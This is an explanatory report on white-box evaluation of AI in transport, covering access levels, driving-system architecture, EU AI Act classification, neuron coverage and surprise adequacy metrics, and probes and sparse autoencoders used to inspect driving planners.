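# White-box evaluation of high-risk AI in transport

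## What white-box evaluation means for transport AI

White-box evaluation tests an AI system using its internals as well as its inputs and outputs. The internals include the weights (the numbers set during training), the activations (the values a model's artificial neurons take while it processes an input), the intermediate outputs that one component passes to the next, and the system's rules, logs and training data. Black-box evaluation uses only the inputs and outputs. A black-box tester can establish that a truck braked as a pedestrian stepped out, and a white-box evaluator can also investigate whether the truck's software had detected the pedestrian or had reacted to a shadow on the road.

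The difference matters most for high-risk systems, whose failure can seriously harm people. In a white paper for the US Department of Transportation, *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation*, Yu, Hulse and Irshad (2024) list missed pedestrians, wrong vehicle positions and imprecise lane identification among the hazards that AI can bring to transport. All three errors begin inside the system, sometimes before they visibly affect the vehicle's movement. Researchers can look for them there with several methods, which complement one another and require different kinds of access. No known standard combines these methods into one procedure.

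### What the evaluator can see

AI auditors took their terms for levels of access from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sets out the usual levels. With black-box access, an evaluator designs inputs, runs the system and analyses the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inside, such as some of the activations or the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. White-box access gives the evaluator full access to the model, including all weights, activations and gradients (which measure how far a small change in an input or a weight would shift the output), and the freedom to train the model further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to material around the model, which includes source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

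The level of access determines which techniques are possible. Anyone who can run the system can try it on a test set. An evaluator with access to the model's gradients can also calculate which small change to a camera image would most disturb the steering, while a black-box tester has to search by trial and error. To trace a fault to the examples the model learned it from, the evaluator needs the training data.

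Papers define white-, grey-, and black-box access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, counts training data as white-box material and logs as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes both as "outside the box", separate from the three cumulative levels. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), white-box access includes the source code but typically not the training data. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), black-box access sometimes includes a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers.

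| What the evaluator examines | What that could be for an automated truck | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | The path driven, steering, braking, indicators | Black-box |
| Intermediate outputs and logs | Detected objects, predicted movements, fault messages with their times | Logs are grey-box in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, outside-the-box in *Frontier AI Auditing* |
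| Weights and activations | The network's learned numbers and its response to one camera frame | White-box, though Casper and colleagues count a partial view of activations as grey-box |
| Training data | Recorded drives, with labels for lanes, vehicles and people | White-box in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, outside-the-box for Casper and colleagues |
| Design documents | Requirements, source code, intended operating conditions | Outside-the-box for Casper and colleagues |

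A test report that mentions "white-box access" may therefore not make clear whether anyone looked at the training data, and Casper and colleagues want auditors to state what access they had along with their results. The wide sense of white-box evaluation, which covers everything below the first row of the table, is more useful for vehicles because much of the readable evidence about a vehicle is in its logs and its components' outputs. An evaluator can learn a good deal from those without opening the weight files.

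### Inside a driving system

An automated truck on a two-lane road might reach roadworks where cones close its lane. The open lane is on the other side of a solid line, which traffic may not normally cross, and a worker in a reflective jacket waves the truck across. A human driver would look at the worker, check for oncoming traffic and cross.

In a modular driving system, several components share that work. Fernández Llorca et al. (2025), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, describe them as operational layers:

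- Localisation establishes the truck's position and heading on a digital map, which may still show the closed lane as open.
- Perception detects and interprets what is around the truck: the cones, the line, the worker, a van coming the other way.
- Prediction estimates what the people and vehicles will do next, for instance whether the van will slow down. Fernández Llorca et al. treat it as a part of perception.
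- Planning combines the truck's position, the traffic rules, the state of any signals and the predicted movements into a path with speeds.
- Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

One further layer handles communication with people inside and outside the vehicle, and another, system management, handles faults and logs. AI has its largest role in localisation, perception, planning and communication. It has a smaller role in control and is used only occasionally in system management.

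The outputs passed between modules are convenient to inspect. If the truck stops at the cones and stays there, these outputs show whether perception missed the worker, or whether it detected the worker correctly and the planner found no permitted path. The two failures look the same from outside, but an engineer would repair them in different parts of the system.

An end-to-end driving model is a learned model that maps sensor data to a planned path without a chain of separately engineered modules. Anything it has learned about hand signals is somewhere in its weights and activations, which are unlabeled. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes in images and text and produces driving actions, often with written reasoning. An evaluator can read that reasoning, which might well mention the worker's signal, but the text alone doesn't show whether it influenced the steering.

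People who test modular or end-to-end driving systems often use more than one of black-box, grey-box and white-box testing. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore let respondents choose several approaches when they surveyed 100 people who test or research these systems for *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*. They list a lack of comprehensive testing criteria among the field's remaining problems.

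### Trucks, delivery vehicles and the software behind them

AI in logistics includes automated vehicles and systems that do not drive. *“人工智能+交通运输”典型应用场景建设指引（第一批）* (2026), guidance from China's Ministry of Transport on typical uses of AI in transport, encourages automated heavy trucks that travel in platoons (close-running convoys) on motorways and freight corridors. It also covers dispatch software for freight yards and equipment that picks up, positions and loads containers or bulk goods such as coal and grain. Other software it describes calculates the best route from road conditions, weather and traffic controls, and sends it to vehicles on the road.

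Some official testers already collect internal evidence from small driverless delivery vehicles. The Beijing Municipal Commission of Transport's trial method for assessing these vehicles, *北京市无人配送车能力评估内容与方法（试行）* (2024), requires a record of the driving mode (including any moment when the automated system disengages), the vehicle's position, speed, lights, braking and steering, and video of the surroundings. It also requires the positions of the moving and stationary objects that the vehicle perceived. These positions are an intermediate output, and they let an assessor compare where the vehicle placed a pedestrian with where the pedestrian stood.

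The internals of dispatch and routing software are more likely to be constraints, costs and priorities than camera features. A mistake in them can still endanger a vehicle, for example by sending an automated truck outside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its makers designed it for.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

"High-risk" also has a legal meaning that is narrower than the everyday one. Under the *EU AI Act*, the European Union's general law on AI, a system connected with a regulated product is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or be such a product itself. And the product must require a conformity assessment by a third party, an outside check before it goes on the market. (A separate list, in Annex III, makes certain uses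 of AI high-risk by a different path.)

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) clarified the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. It also qualifies, whatever its purpose, if its "failure or malfunctioning" endangers them. A recital excludes from the first test systems that solely assist users, optimise performance or make a service more efficient. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) illustrate the second test with lane assistance, which a provider may intend only to improve the experience of driving, but which can cause a collision if a malfunction steers the car unexpectedly. The draft predates the July amendment, but the example still holds because the amendment left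 the second test unchanged.

Most of a driving system passes at least one of these tests. Fernández Llorca et al. find it intuitive to count the AI in every operational layer as a safety component, but they note that this fits awkwardly with machinery law. That law defines a safety component as a part the machine does not need in order to function, such as an emergency stop, whereas a driverless truck cannot function without perception. The European Commission avoids this conflict in its draft by treating the AI Act's definition as independent of those in sectoral laws.

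It is less clear whether routing software qualifies. A program that sends a truck on a needlessly long route causes delay and expense, which the draft does not count as endangerment. One that directs a tall truck towards a low bridge does endanger people, but to qualify it would also have to be part of a product covered by the Annex I laws.

Even when an AI system in a truck is classified as high-risk, the Act's detailed duties do not apply directly to the truck maker. Motor vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, which covers products that remain subject to their own sectoral laws, and only a few articles of the Act apply to them. One of these, Article 109 of the *EU AI Act*, requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts implementing acts on AI safety components under Regulation 2019/2144, the EU's law on general vehicle safety. Those requirements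 cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission will decide what form they take in the vehicle approval rules, and "take into account" gives it some discretion. None of the requirements amounts to white-box evaluation, but good records, documentation and data would give a white-box evaluator material to work with.

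The July 2026 regulation also moved machinery, including warehouse forklifts, into Section B. The Commission must write the corresponding AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, oppose the change. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise the driver's colleague stepping out from behind a stack of boxes. The forklift keeps no record that would let the driver establish whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Their argument is about legislation, but the missing record would be white-box evidence.

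### The same path for different reasons

*AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving systems, describes two common ways developers score driving models. In open-loop evaluation, testers feed a model recorded sensor data and compare the path it predicts with the path an expert drove. In closed-loop evaluation, the model drives in a simulation that responds to its actions.

Suppose an open-loop benchmark contains 500 recordings of roadworks like those the truck met. In every one, a worker waves traffic across the solid line and the vehicle in front crosses it. Model A crosses because of the worker's signal, while model B crosses because it follows the vehicle in front. Both reproduce the expert's path in every recording and get a perfect score. On a real road, a worker raises a flat palm just after the vehicle ahead has crossed, because a digger is about to swing into the lane.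 Model A waits, but model B follows the vehicle into the digger's path.

More recordings would help only slowly. If the worker and the vehicle ahead give conflicting cues in one scene out of a thousand, the probability that 500 independently chosen scenes contain no such conflict is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61%. If one such scene were included and model B failed it, model B's score would fall only from 100% to 99.8%. A closed-loop test would expose the fault only if somebody had built the conflicting scene into the simulation.

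Casper and colleagues describe the same problem in other fields, where a system with biased reasoning can still pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination. They add that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the flaw. The International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) similarly warns that vehicle manufacturers may fit their systems to predefined scenarios, so authorities should keep updating and randomising those scenarios.

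A black-box tester could also separate the two models with a counterfactual test, which changes one thing, holds the rest fixed and measures how the decision changes. Here the tester would keep the vehicle in front, turn the wave into a raised palm, and compare the paths. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* stresses that black-box results also have the advantage of being faithful to how the system would behave in practice. But the tester first has to think of that change, out of a very large number of possible ones. An evaluator with access to the training data would see that the two cues always appeared together, and one with access to model B's activations might find that they respond strongly to the vehicle ahead and hardly at all to the worker's arm. From either finding, the evaluator would know which scene to build.

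Other checks start from different questions about the same truck and the same worker:

- An evaluator who measures test coverage asks whether any test so far has exercised the parts of the network that respond to a waving worker.
- With access to the activations, a researcher can ask whether the network represents the signal at all, and whether the planned path depends on it.
- For the traffic rules, the question is whether the worker's signal takes priority over the ban on crossing a solid line, and on what conditions.
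- If a VLA model gives the worker as its reason, would it still cross with the worker erased from the image?
- Anyone looking for rare situations needs to know how many examples combine roadworks, a hand signal and a solid line, and which variants are missing.
- A test engineer asks what the truck does if a camera fails halfway across the line, or if the worker makes a gesture that never occurred in training.
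- Where the system records its uncertainty, an evaluator can ask how much doubt it attached to reading the gesture as "go", and whether that doubt made the truck slow down.

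## Measuring how much of a neural network the tests exercise

Coverage measures how much of a system its tests have exercised. In ordinary software, it is usually the share of a program's lines or branches that run during testing. If a braking routine has a branch for obstacles closer than ten metres, and no test puts an obstacle that close, a coverage tool will list the branch as never run, so the tester knows to write a test for it next.

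Line coverage shows much less about a neural network, because almost all of the code runs for every image. The same lines multiply numbers by weights and add up the results whether the camera shows an empty road or a worker with a raised palm. The weights hold what the network has learned, and no line of code corresponds to a worker. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) gave ten random test images to each of three driving networks. Processing the images ran 100% of the code, but strongly activated only 2.5%, 3.1% and 3.9% of the networks' neurons.

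### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting neurons instead of lines. The tester chooses a threshold, and a neuron counts as active when its output is higher. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that exceed the threshold on at least one test input:

$$NC(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \exists x\in T,\ out(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|}$$

Here T is the set of test inputs, N the set of neurons, and t the threshold. (The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires every input to activate the neuron, but the paper's text says "at least one", as does *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing neural networks.)

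Suppose a tiny network has four neurons, and a tester shows it three frames from the roadworks:

| Frame | N1 | N2 | N3 | N4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cones | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Cones and a waving worker | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

With a threshold of 0.5, N1 and N2 count as covered, so coverage is 2/4, or 50%. The third frame adds no coverage, although it is the only one with a person in it. If the tester lowers the threshold to 0.35, N3 also counts and coverage rises to 75% with no new tests. Published thresholds differ by more than this. Pei and colleagues used 0.75 for the driving figures above, while *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used 0.2 for another group of driving networks, so the two papers' percentages are not directly comparable.

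### Finer measures

A single threshold discards most of the information in a neuron's output. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, describe many attempts to use more of it. One group, published in 2018 under the name DeepGauge, starts from the lowest and highest output of each neuron on the training data. For k-multisection neuron coverage, the tester divides this range into k equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach:

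$$KMNC(T)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}\text{sections of } n \text{ reached by } T}{k\,|N|}$$

If each neuron in the example ranged from 0 to 1 during training and k is 4, the three frames together reach two sections for each of N1, N2 and N3 and one for N4, which is 7 of the 16 sections, or 44%.

Two other DeepGauge criteria concern outputs outside the training range. Suppose a fourth frame, taken facing a low sun, raises N4's output to 1.3, which is above its range. Strong neuron activation coverage is the share of neurons that some test has pushed above their range, here 1 in 4. Neuron boundary coverage counts the regions both above and below each neuron's range, so the same frame covers 1 region in 8.

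Layer-wise criteria compare a neuron with the others in its layer. Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one input. If the four neurons form one layer and k is 1, N1 is the most active on the empty road and N2 on the other two frames, so coverage is again 2 out of 4.

None of these measures would reveal the gap in the 500 roadworks recordings described earlier, where a waving worker and a vehicle crossing ahead always appeared together. Suppose one neuron responds to the wave and another to the vehicle, though Pei and colleagues caution that a neuron does not always match one object. Both neurons are active in every recording, so both count as covered, even though no recording shows one active without the other. A criterion called DeepCT measures coverage of combinations of neurons within a layer. This pair has four on-off combinations,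 and the recordings cover only one. Covering every combination is difficult because a layer of 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and so almost two million combinations.

### Surprise adequacy

Surprise adequacy measures how unusual a test input is for the network, compared with its training data. The tester records the outputs of chosen neurons for an input x as a list of numbers, the activation trace α(x), and does the same for every training input. The likelihood-based version estimates how common such a trace was in training:

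$$LSA(x)=-\log\left(\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}K\big(\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_i)\big)\right)$$

Here m is the number of training inputs, and K is a function that is large when two traces are close together and small when they are far apart. An input whose trace is far from all the training traces gets a high score.

The distance-based version is a ratio of two distances:

$$DSA(x)=\frac{\|\alpha(x)-\alpha(x_a)\|}{\|\alpha(x_a)-\alpha(x_b)\|}$$

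In this formula, x_a is the training input nearest to x in the class that the network predicts for x, and x_b is the training input nearest to x_a in any other class. If x is 3 units from x_a, and x_a is 2 units from x_b, the score is 1.5. The input is further from its predicted class than that class is from its neighbour, so the prediction is worth checking. This version needs classes, such as "pedestrian" and "cyclist", so it does not apply to a network that outputs a continuous steering angle. For that network, a tester can use the likelihood-based version.

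To turn scores into coverage, the tester divides their range into equal buckets and reports the share that contain at least one test. On this view, a good test set runs from familiar inputs to very strange ones.

### Generating tests with coverage as a guide

Testers also use coverage to decide which new tests to make. The usual procedure is a loop:

1. Take a recorded frame and alter it, for instance by darkening it or adding fog.
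2. Run the network on the altered frame and record the active neurons.
3. If coverage has risen, keep the frame and alter it further. Otherwise discard it and try another change.
4. Check the network's output against an expected relation.

The last step is necessary because nobody has labelled the altered frame with a correct answer. *DeepXplore* and *DeepTest*, early versions of this procedure, solved that problem differently.

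Pei and colleagues let several networks check one another. They started from an input on which all the networks agreed, and altered it to make one network disagree while also activating a neuron that no test had yet activated. For networks that sort inputs into classes, their program increased this quantity:

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x)$$

The first term is the other networks' confidence in the original class c, the second is the chosen network j's confidence in that class, and the third is the output of the inactive neuron n. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the three terms. The program used the networks' gradients to choose each change to the image.

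The driving networks were variants of a design by the chip maker Nvidia, trained on data from a public contest run by the online school Udacity. From 2,000 starting frames, the program found between 1,720 and 1,930 altered frames per network on which the networks disagreed. In one case, a network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. A disagreement means that at least one network is probably wrong but does not show which one, and the method cannot detect a mistake that all the networks share.

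Tian and colleagues needed only one network at a time to detect errors. They expected fog, rain or a small shift of the camera to leave the steering angle roughly unchanged. They reported an error when the squared difference between the network's angle and the human driver's exceeded λ times the network's average squared error on unaltered images. With λ set to 5, one of their networks, Chauffeur, could differ from the human driver by almost 14 degrees before they reported an error.

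The 100 starting images covered 46% of the neurons in Chauffeur's image-processing part. Adding 7,000 altered images chosen without guidance raised coverage to 75%. A guided search, which combined changes and reused images that had already raised coverage, reached 88% with only 254 images.

Tian and colleagues reported 6,339 errors across three networks that had placed second, third and sixth in the Udacity contest, and on inspection judged 130 of them to be false alarms. The guided search produced only 820 of the errors, while fog alone produced 4,448, of which 4,112 came from a single network, Rambo. The total also depends heavily on λ, with rain errors falling from 741 to 63 when λ rises from 5 to 10. The experiment is good evidence that simple changes in weather could badly mislead these networks, but much weaker evidence that neuron coverage was needed to find these errors.

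*DeepTest* also contains an early sign that coverage and driving behaviour may be only loosely connected. Tian and colleagues measured the rank correlation between each image's coverage and the steering angle the network produced for it. The correlation was 0.78 for one network, but −0.10 and −0.11 for the other two. All three results were statistically significant, which the researchers took as support for using coverage as a guide. However, correlations near −0.1 are weak, so coverage is a poor predictor of steering angle for two of the three networks.

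### Does higher coverage find more faults?

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li and colleagues, 2019) challenges the assumption that tests find more faults in a neural network when they exercise more of it, as people expect of tests for ordinary software. As Guo and colleagues summarise the work, inputs that raise coverage often come from methods that alter images in ways likely to fool a network, and the faults are largely due to those alterations rather than the coverage. On natural inputs, Li and colleagues found no significant correlation between coverage based on neuron outputs and the rate of misclassification.

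In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues generated tests to increase neuron coverage, then assessed how many errors the tests found, how natural the images looked, and whether the network's predictions were spread evenly over the classes. The spread matters because a test set that produces the same wrong answer a thousand times may have found only one fault. Guo and colleagues report that the findings cast doubt on coverage as a target, since pursuing it may make the tests worse on these measures.

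Pei and colleagues compared their search with and without the coverage term in three runs on handwritten digits. With the term, the search found fewer disagreements in every run (776 instead of 871 in the first), but the images differed more from their starting points. The researchers argued that this was worthwhile because tiny changes to one bad image can easily produce many more disagreements. This is reasonable, but images that differ more in their pixels do not necessarily reveal different faults.

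Altered images may also stop being valid tests. A frame rotated by 30 degrees may require a different steering angle, so a large change in the network's output is not necessarily an error. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) note in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* that methods which alter inputs directly, including *DeepXplore*, offer limited control over whether the altered input keeps its original meaning.

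A larger test set tends to have both higher coverage and more errors, so Yan and colleagues later compared sets of equal size that contained different proportions of deliberately misleading images. Surprise coverage rose with the number of errors, while criteria based on neuron outputs did not. Wang and colleagues also found surprise coverage more indicative of natural errors. But surprise coverage had little relation to the variety of classes in a test set. Basic neuron coverage did reflect that variety, at least when there were few classes. Jahangirova and colleagues found both kinds of coverage less sensitive to errors than mutation testing, in which testers make small changes to the network and check whether the tests detect them.

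Researchers have also responded by designing better criteria. NeuraL Coverage, from 2023, replaces the on-off count with a record of how much each neuron's output varies across the tests and how the neurons in a layer vary together. This keeps information that the on-off count loses, but a fuller description of a network's activity does not necessarily indicate how safe the network is. Guo and colleagues conclude from 19 empirical studies that structural coverage is only weakly related to qualities such as robustness and fairness. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022), which proposes its own testing method, also says that high coverage does not show that testing is effective.

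### Choosing which recordings to label

Coverage can also help developers choose which test inputs to label. A truck company may have a million recorded frames but only enough money to label 200, so it can use a test-selection metric to rank them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 such metrics, including random choice, in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*. They tested budgets of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs on images, text and Android apps.

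Eight of the 30 settings used networks that predict steering angles from Udacity images. Four contained only the original test images. In the other four, half the images had a distribution shift, meaning they differed from the kind of data used in training. The shift was image corruption such as blur and bad weather, deliberately misleading alterations, a higher share of sharp turns, or pictures from another driving dataset.

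In six of the eight settings, neuron coverage was in the statistically best group for finding faults. It selected an average of 66 images with wrong steering angles, against 38 for random choice. The researchers also grouped similar mistakes to avoid counting one fault many times, and neuron coverage found about 12 groups against 7 or 8. It beat random choice on three of the four sets of unaltered images, so misleading alterations cannot fully explain its results.

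The result does not hold for classification or for measuring how well a network drives. Across the 22 settings with classes, neuron coverage selected about 9 mispredicted inputs on average, compared with about 16 for random choice and 105 for distance-based surprise. When Zhang and colleagues used the selected steering images to estimate a network's overall accuracy, neuron coverage was off by 20 percentage points on average, the worst result of any metric, while random choice was off by 1.6. A method that selects unusual images will find more mistakes but estimate overall accuracy poorly, because those images do not represent ordinary driving.

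The metrics' rankings changed little between types of shift. Their running times differed more. Selecting 200 images in each of the eight steering settings took 55 seconds in total with neuron coverage, 83 with likelihood-based surprise and 1,960 with k-multisection coverage.

### Covering features that people can name

Even when an uncovered neuron leads to a real fault, an engineer can't tell from the neuron what the fault is. *SEFAR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) instead organises tests around recognisable features of a scene. One of its requirements is that a car should not accelerate when another vehicle is less than ten metres ahead in the same lane, whatever that vehicle's colour or type.

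Features of the scene are arranged in a tree, from general ("vehicle in front") to specific ("truck"). An image generator changes one feature and keeps the rest of the scene, and the program checks whether the network still meets the requirement. A second model then answers questions about the failed images to identify their common features, and the next round of tests concentrates on those. In the driving example, the network consistently failed when the vehicle ahead was changed to blue, green or teal, or to a truck. The analysis of failed images had added teal, which was not in the original tree.

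This is close to a counterfactual test, provided that the generator really changes nothing else. It also uses the network's outputs, with no need for its activations. An engineer can act on "fails when the car ahead is teal" more easily than on "neuron 1,204 never exceeded 0.75". On the other hand, a tree of features contains only what people or the second model can name, whereas neuron coverage can point to activity that nobody thought to describe. (Coverage of whole road situations is a separate matter, for the section on rare situations.)

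### What a coverage figure can support

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage. If a set of roadworks tests leaves a large part of a network inactive, the evaluator has a reason to look for frames that activate it, though that part may have nothing to do with roadworks. Some neurons may also be almost impossible to activate, which is why Pei and colleagues left out the last, fully connected layers of their driving networks when they aimed for 100% coverage.

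High coverage shows only that the tests activated most of the neurons, by the chosen definition. It does not establish that the outputs were correct, that the tests included the dangerous combinations, or that the vehicle will rarely fail. An evaluator can compare the coverage of two test sets on the same network if the threshold, layers and scaling are the same, but a comparison between two different trucks would mean very little.

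There is also little evidence for newer driving models. Guo and colleagues found that most research used older image classifiers, while vision transformers and large language models, on which many VLA models are built, remained largely unexplored. Recording billions of activations for each test also takes substantial computing resources. A more useful coverage report for an automated truck would therefore give the threshold, the layers and the number of frames, and list the new tests the measurement prompted and the confirmed driving faults those tests found.

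## Finding what a driving network has learned from its internal activity

Coverage measures whether a neuron was active, but not what its activity represents. To find out whether the truck's network distinguishes a raised palm from a wave, an evaluator has to study the activations themselves.

Each layer passes its activations to the next as a list of numbers. A list of 384 numbers can be treated as a point in a 384-dimensional space. A concept such as "person ahead" may correspond to a direction in that space, so that the point moves in that direction when a person appears. Researchers look for directions rather than single neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

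Evaluators have three main methods for finding what a driving network has learned from its internal activity. A probe predicts a chosen concept from the network's activations. A sparse autoencoder splits the activations into features that nobody chose in advance. An intervention changes a feature and reruns the rest of the network.

### Probing for a chosen concept

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network, whose own weights stay fixed. For a list of activations f, it computes a score:

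$$s=w\cdot f+b$$

The researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to labelled examples, and a positive score means the probe predicts the concept is present. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the probe for "worker ahead" has w = (2, −1) and b = −1. A frame with activations (0.9, 0.2) scores 1.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 0.6, so the probe predicts a worker. A frame showing an empty road, with activations (0.3, 0.4), scores −0.8, so the probe predicts no worker.

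Probes this simple are preferable because, as *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns, a more powerful probe can memorise quirks of its training data and learn a relation that the network itself does not compute.

In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) used a driving simulator to make images that differed in only one concept, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which way the pedestrian was walking. They trained probes on the layers of five small vision-language models and tested the probes on a simulated town that was not in the training images. The probes detected a pedestrian almost perfectly at 5 to 20 metres, but less well at 30 to 50 metres. They mostly failed to recover the walking direction, even at short range. A model with extra training on driving showed much the same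 pattern. A hand signal is a finer detail than the direction a whole person is walking, so an evaluator has reason to probe for it at the distance where the truck would need to react.

Theodoridis and colleagues divide wrong answers about images into perceptual failures, where a probe cannot detect the concept in the model's activations, and cognitive failures, where it can. Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026), in *Speed in the Blind Spot*, found both kinds in models' answers about speed. Their probes recovered a vehicle's own speed with an average error of 4.7 to 5.8 km/h, while the models' verbal answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. The speed of other vehicles was only weakly present in the activations, so better wording of the question would not have helped much.

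### Splitting activations into features

Unlike a probe, which can find only labelled concepts, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It converts each list of activations into a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then rebuilds the list from them. Ideally, each feature represents one thing, such as a red light, even where individual neurons respond to several.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, trained autoencoders of this kind on an end-to-end planner. For a list of activations x, the encoder calculates a value for each of 384 features, keeps the 24 highest and sets the rest to zero. The decoder turns these values into a reconstruction, x̂. Training minimises this loss:

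$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{x},x)}{\mathrm{CMSE}(x)}+\frac{1}{32}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\hat{r},r)}{\mathrm{CMSE}(x)}$$

- MSE(x̂, x) is the mean squared difference between the reconstruction and the original. It penalises the autoencoder for losing information.
- CMSE(x) is the mean squared size of the activations after subtracting their average. Dividing by it turns the error into a proportion.
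- The remainder r is the part of x that the reconstruction missed, and r̂ is an attempt to rebuild it from "dead" features, which have not been active for 500 training steps in a row. This term gives dead features something to learn.
- The factor 1/32 keeps the revival of dead features less important than accurate reconstruction.

The loss has no term for sparsity because the limit of 24 active features already enforces it. Other versions set no limit and add a penalty that grows with the total size of the feature values.

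### What a single-camera planner had learned

The planner that Gagvani and colleagues studied uses a front camera, the vehicle's motion over the past four seconds and a route instruction (straight, left or right). It combines these inputs into one list of 384 activations and passes the list through four processing blocks. From the final list, the planner generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, predicts the error of each and selects the path with the lowest predicted error. The researchers trained it on 250,000 samples from a dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo that emphasises rare situations such as roadworks. Its selected paths were on average 1.40 metres from the recorded ones, compared with 1.48 to 1.50 metres for three comparable planners.

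To interpret the features, the researchers grouped those that tended to be active in the same scenes. The four resulting groups were most active in slow straight driving, slow left turns, fast straight driving and slow right turns. When they assigned each of 106,360 validation scenes to its most active group, they recovered the route instruction with 98.3% accuracy, although they had used no labels to form the groups.

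This result is less surprising than it sounds, because the planner receives the route instruction and its past speed as inputs. Gagvani and colleagues therefore checked whether the features also depended on the camera image. They tested 9,000 images, pairing each with every combination of three instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two-thirds came from the instruction and the motion history.

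Next, they used an image editor to change one thing in a scene and recorded which features responded. In one example, they changed a green light to red. A few features changed sharply, and the planned path switched from driving on to a full stop.

Such an edit does not establish that those particular features caused the braking, so the researchers intervened on them directly. They raised one feature, left the others unchanged, converted the features back into activations and reran the rest of the planner:

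$$z_i'=\max(0,\ z_i+\alpha s_i)$$

Here z_i is the feature's value, s_i is a typical amount by which it varies, and α is the strength of the intervention. If a feature that rises with a red light helps to stop the car, raising it by hand should increase braking. Across red lights, added stop signs and added pedestrians, the two effects had the same direction in 61% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The correlation between their sizes was 0.172, which explains only about 3% of the variation. Some features were much more reliable. For example, raising feature 137 increased braking in every scene tested.

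Gagvani and colleagues also used the features to improve the planner. They trained a small adapter that takes the features, a proposed path and the planner's score for it, and predicts how wrong that score is. Correcting the scores this way reduced the error of the selected path by 3.44%. The average rank of the selected path among the 50 candidates improved from 16.7 to 15.6.

Most of that gain did not require the autoencoder. An adapter that used the raw activations reduced the error by 2.74%, and one with an encoder of the same size that started untrained and learned only from the scoring task reduced it by 2.86%. On an error of 1.40 metres, the full reduction with the autoencoder is about 5 centimetres, about 1 centimetre more than with raw activations. All these tests were open-loop, so they do not show how the vehicle would drive with the adapter.

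### Features that affect the wrong score

In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) traced features to particular parts of a driving decision. They mainly studied GTRS, an end-to-end model that scores a fixed set of candidate paths. Separate outputs predict how each path will do on progress, collisions, staying on the road, traffic lights and other criteria. The researchers inserted an autoencoder with 256 features, 64 of them active at once, just before these outputs.

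They first estimated the contribution of each feature i to each output h:

$$\alpha_{h,i}=\frac{\partial f_h}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar{z}_i)$$

The derivative measures how much the output f_h rises when the feature rises slightly, and the bracket measures how far the feature is from its average. If the derivative is 0.2 and the feature is 3 above average, its estimated contribution is 0.6. This estimate is fast but approximate, so the researchers checked the strongest candidates by replacing each feature with its average, recalculating the output and recording the actual change. They kept only the larger effects, which gave them a map from features to scores.

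On this map, features for "car ahead" influenced every output. Some of these links make sense, since a car ahead limits progress and creates a risk of collision. But one such feature, neuron 58, also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute this to a correlation in the data, where a car close ahead often means a junction or a queue at a light. A truck that reaches a red light first would not have that cue.

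They found a different problem in a second model, iPad. When they removed the image from its rear camera, no feature changed. The model had apparently learned to drive without the camera, even though it was connected.

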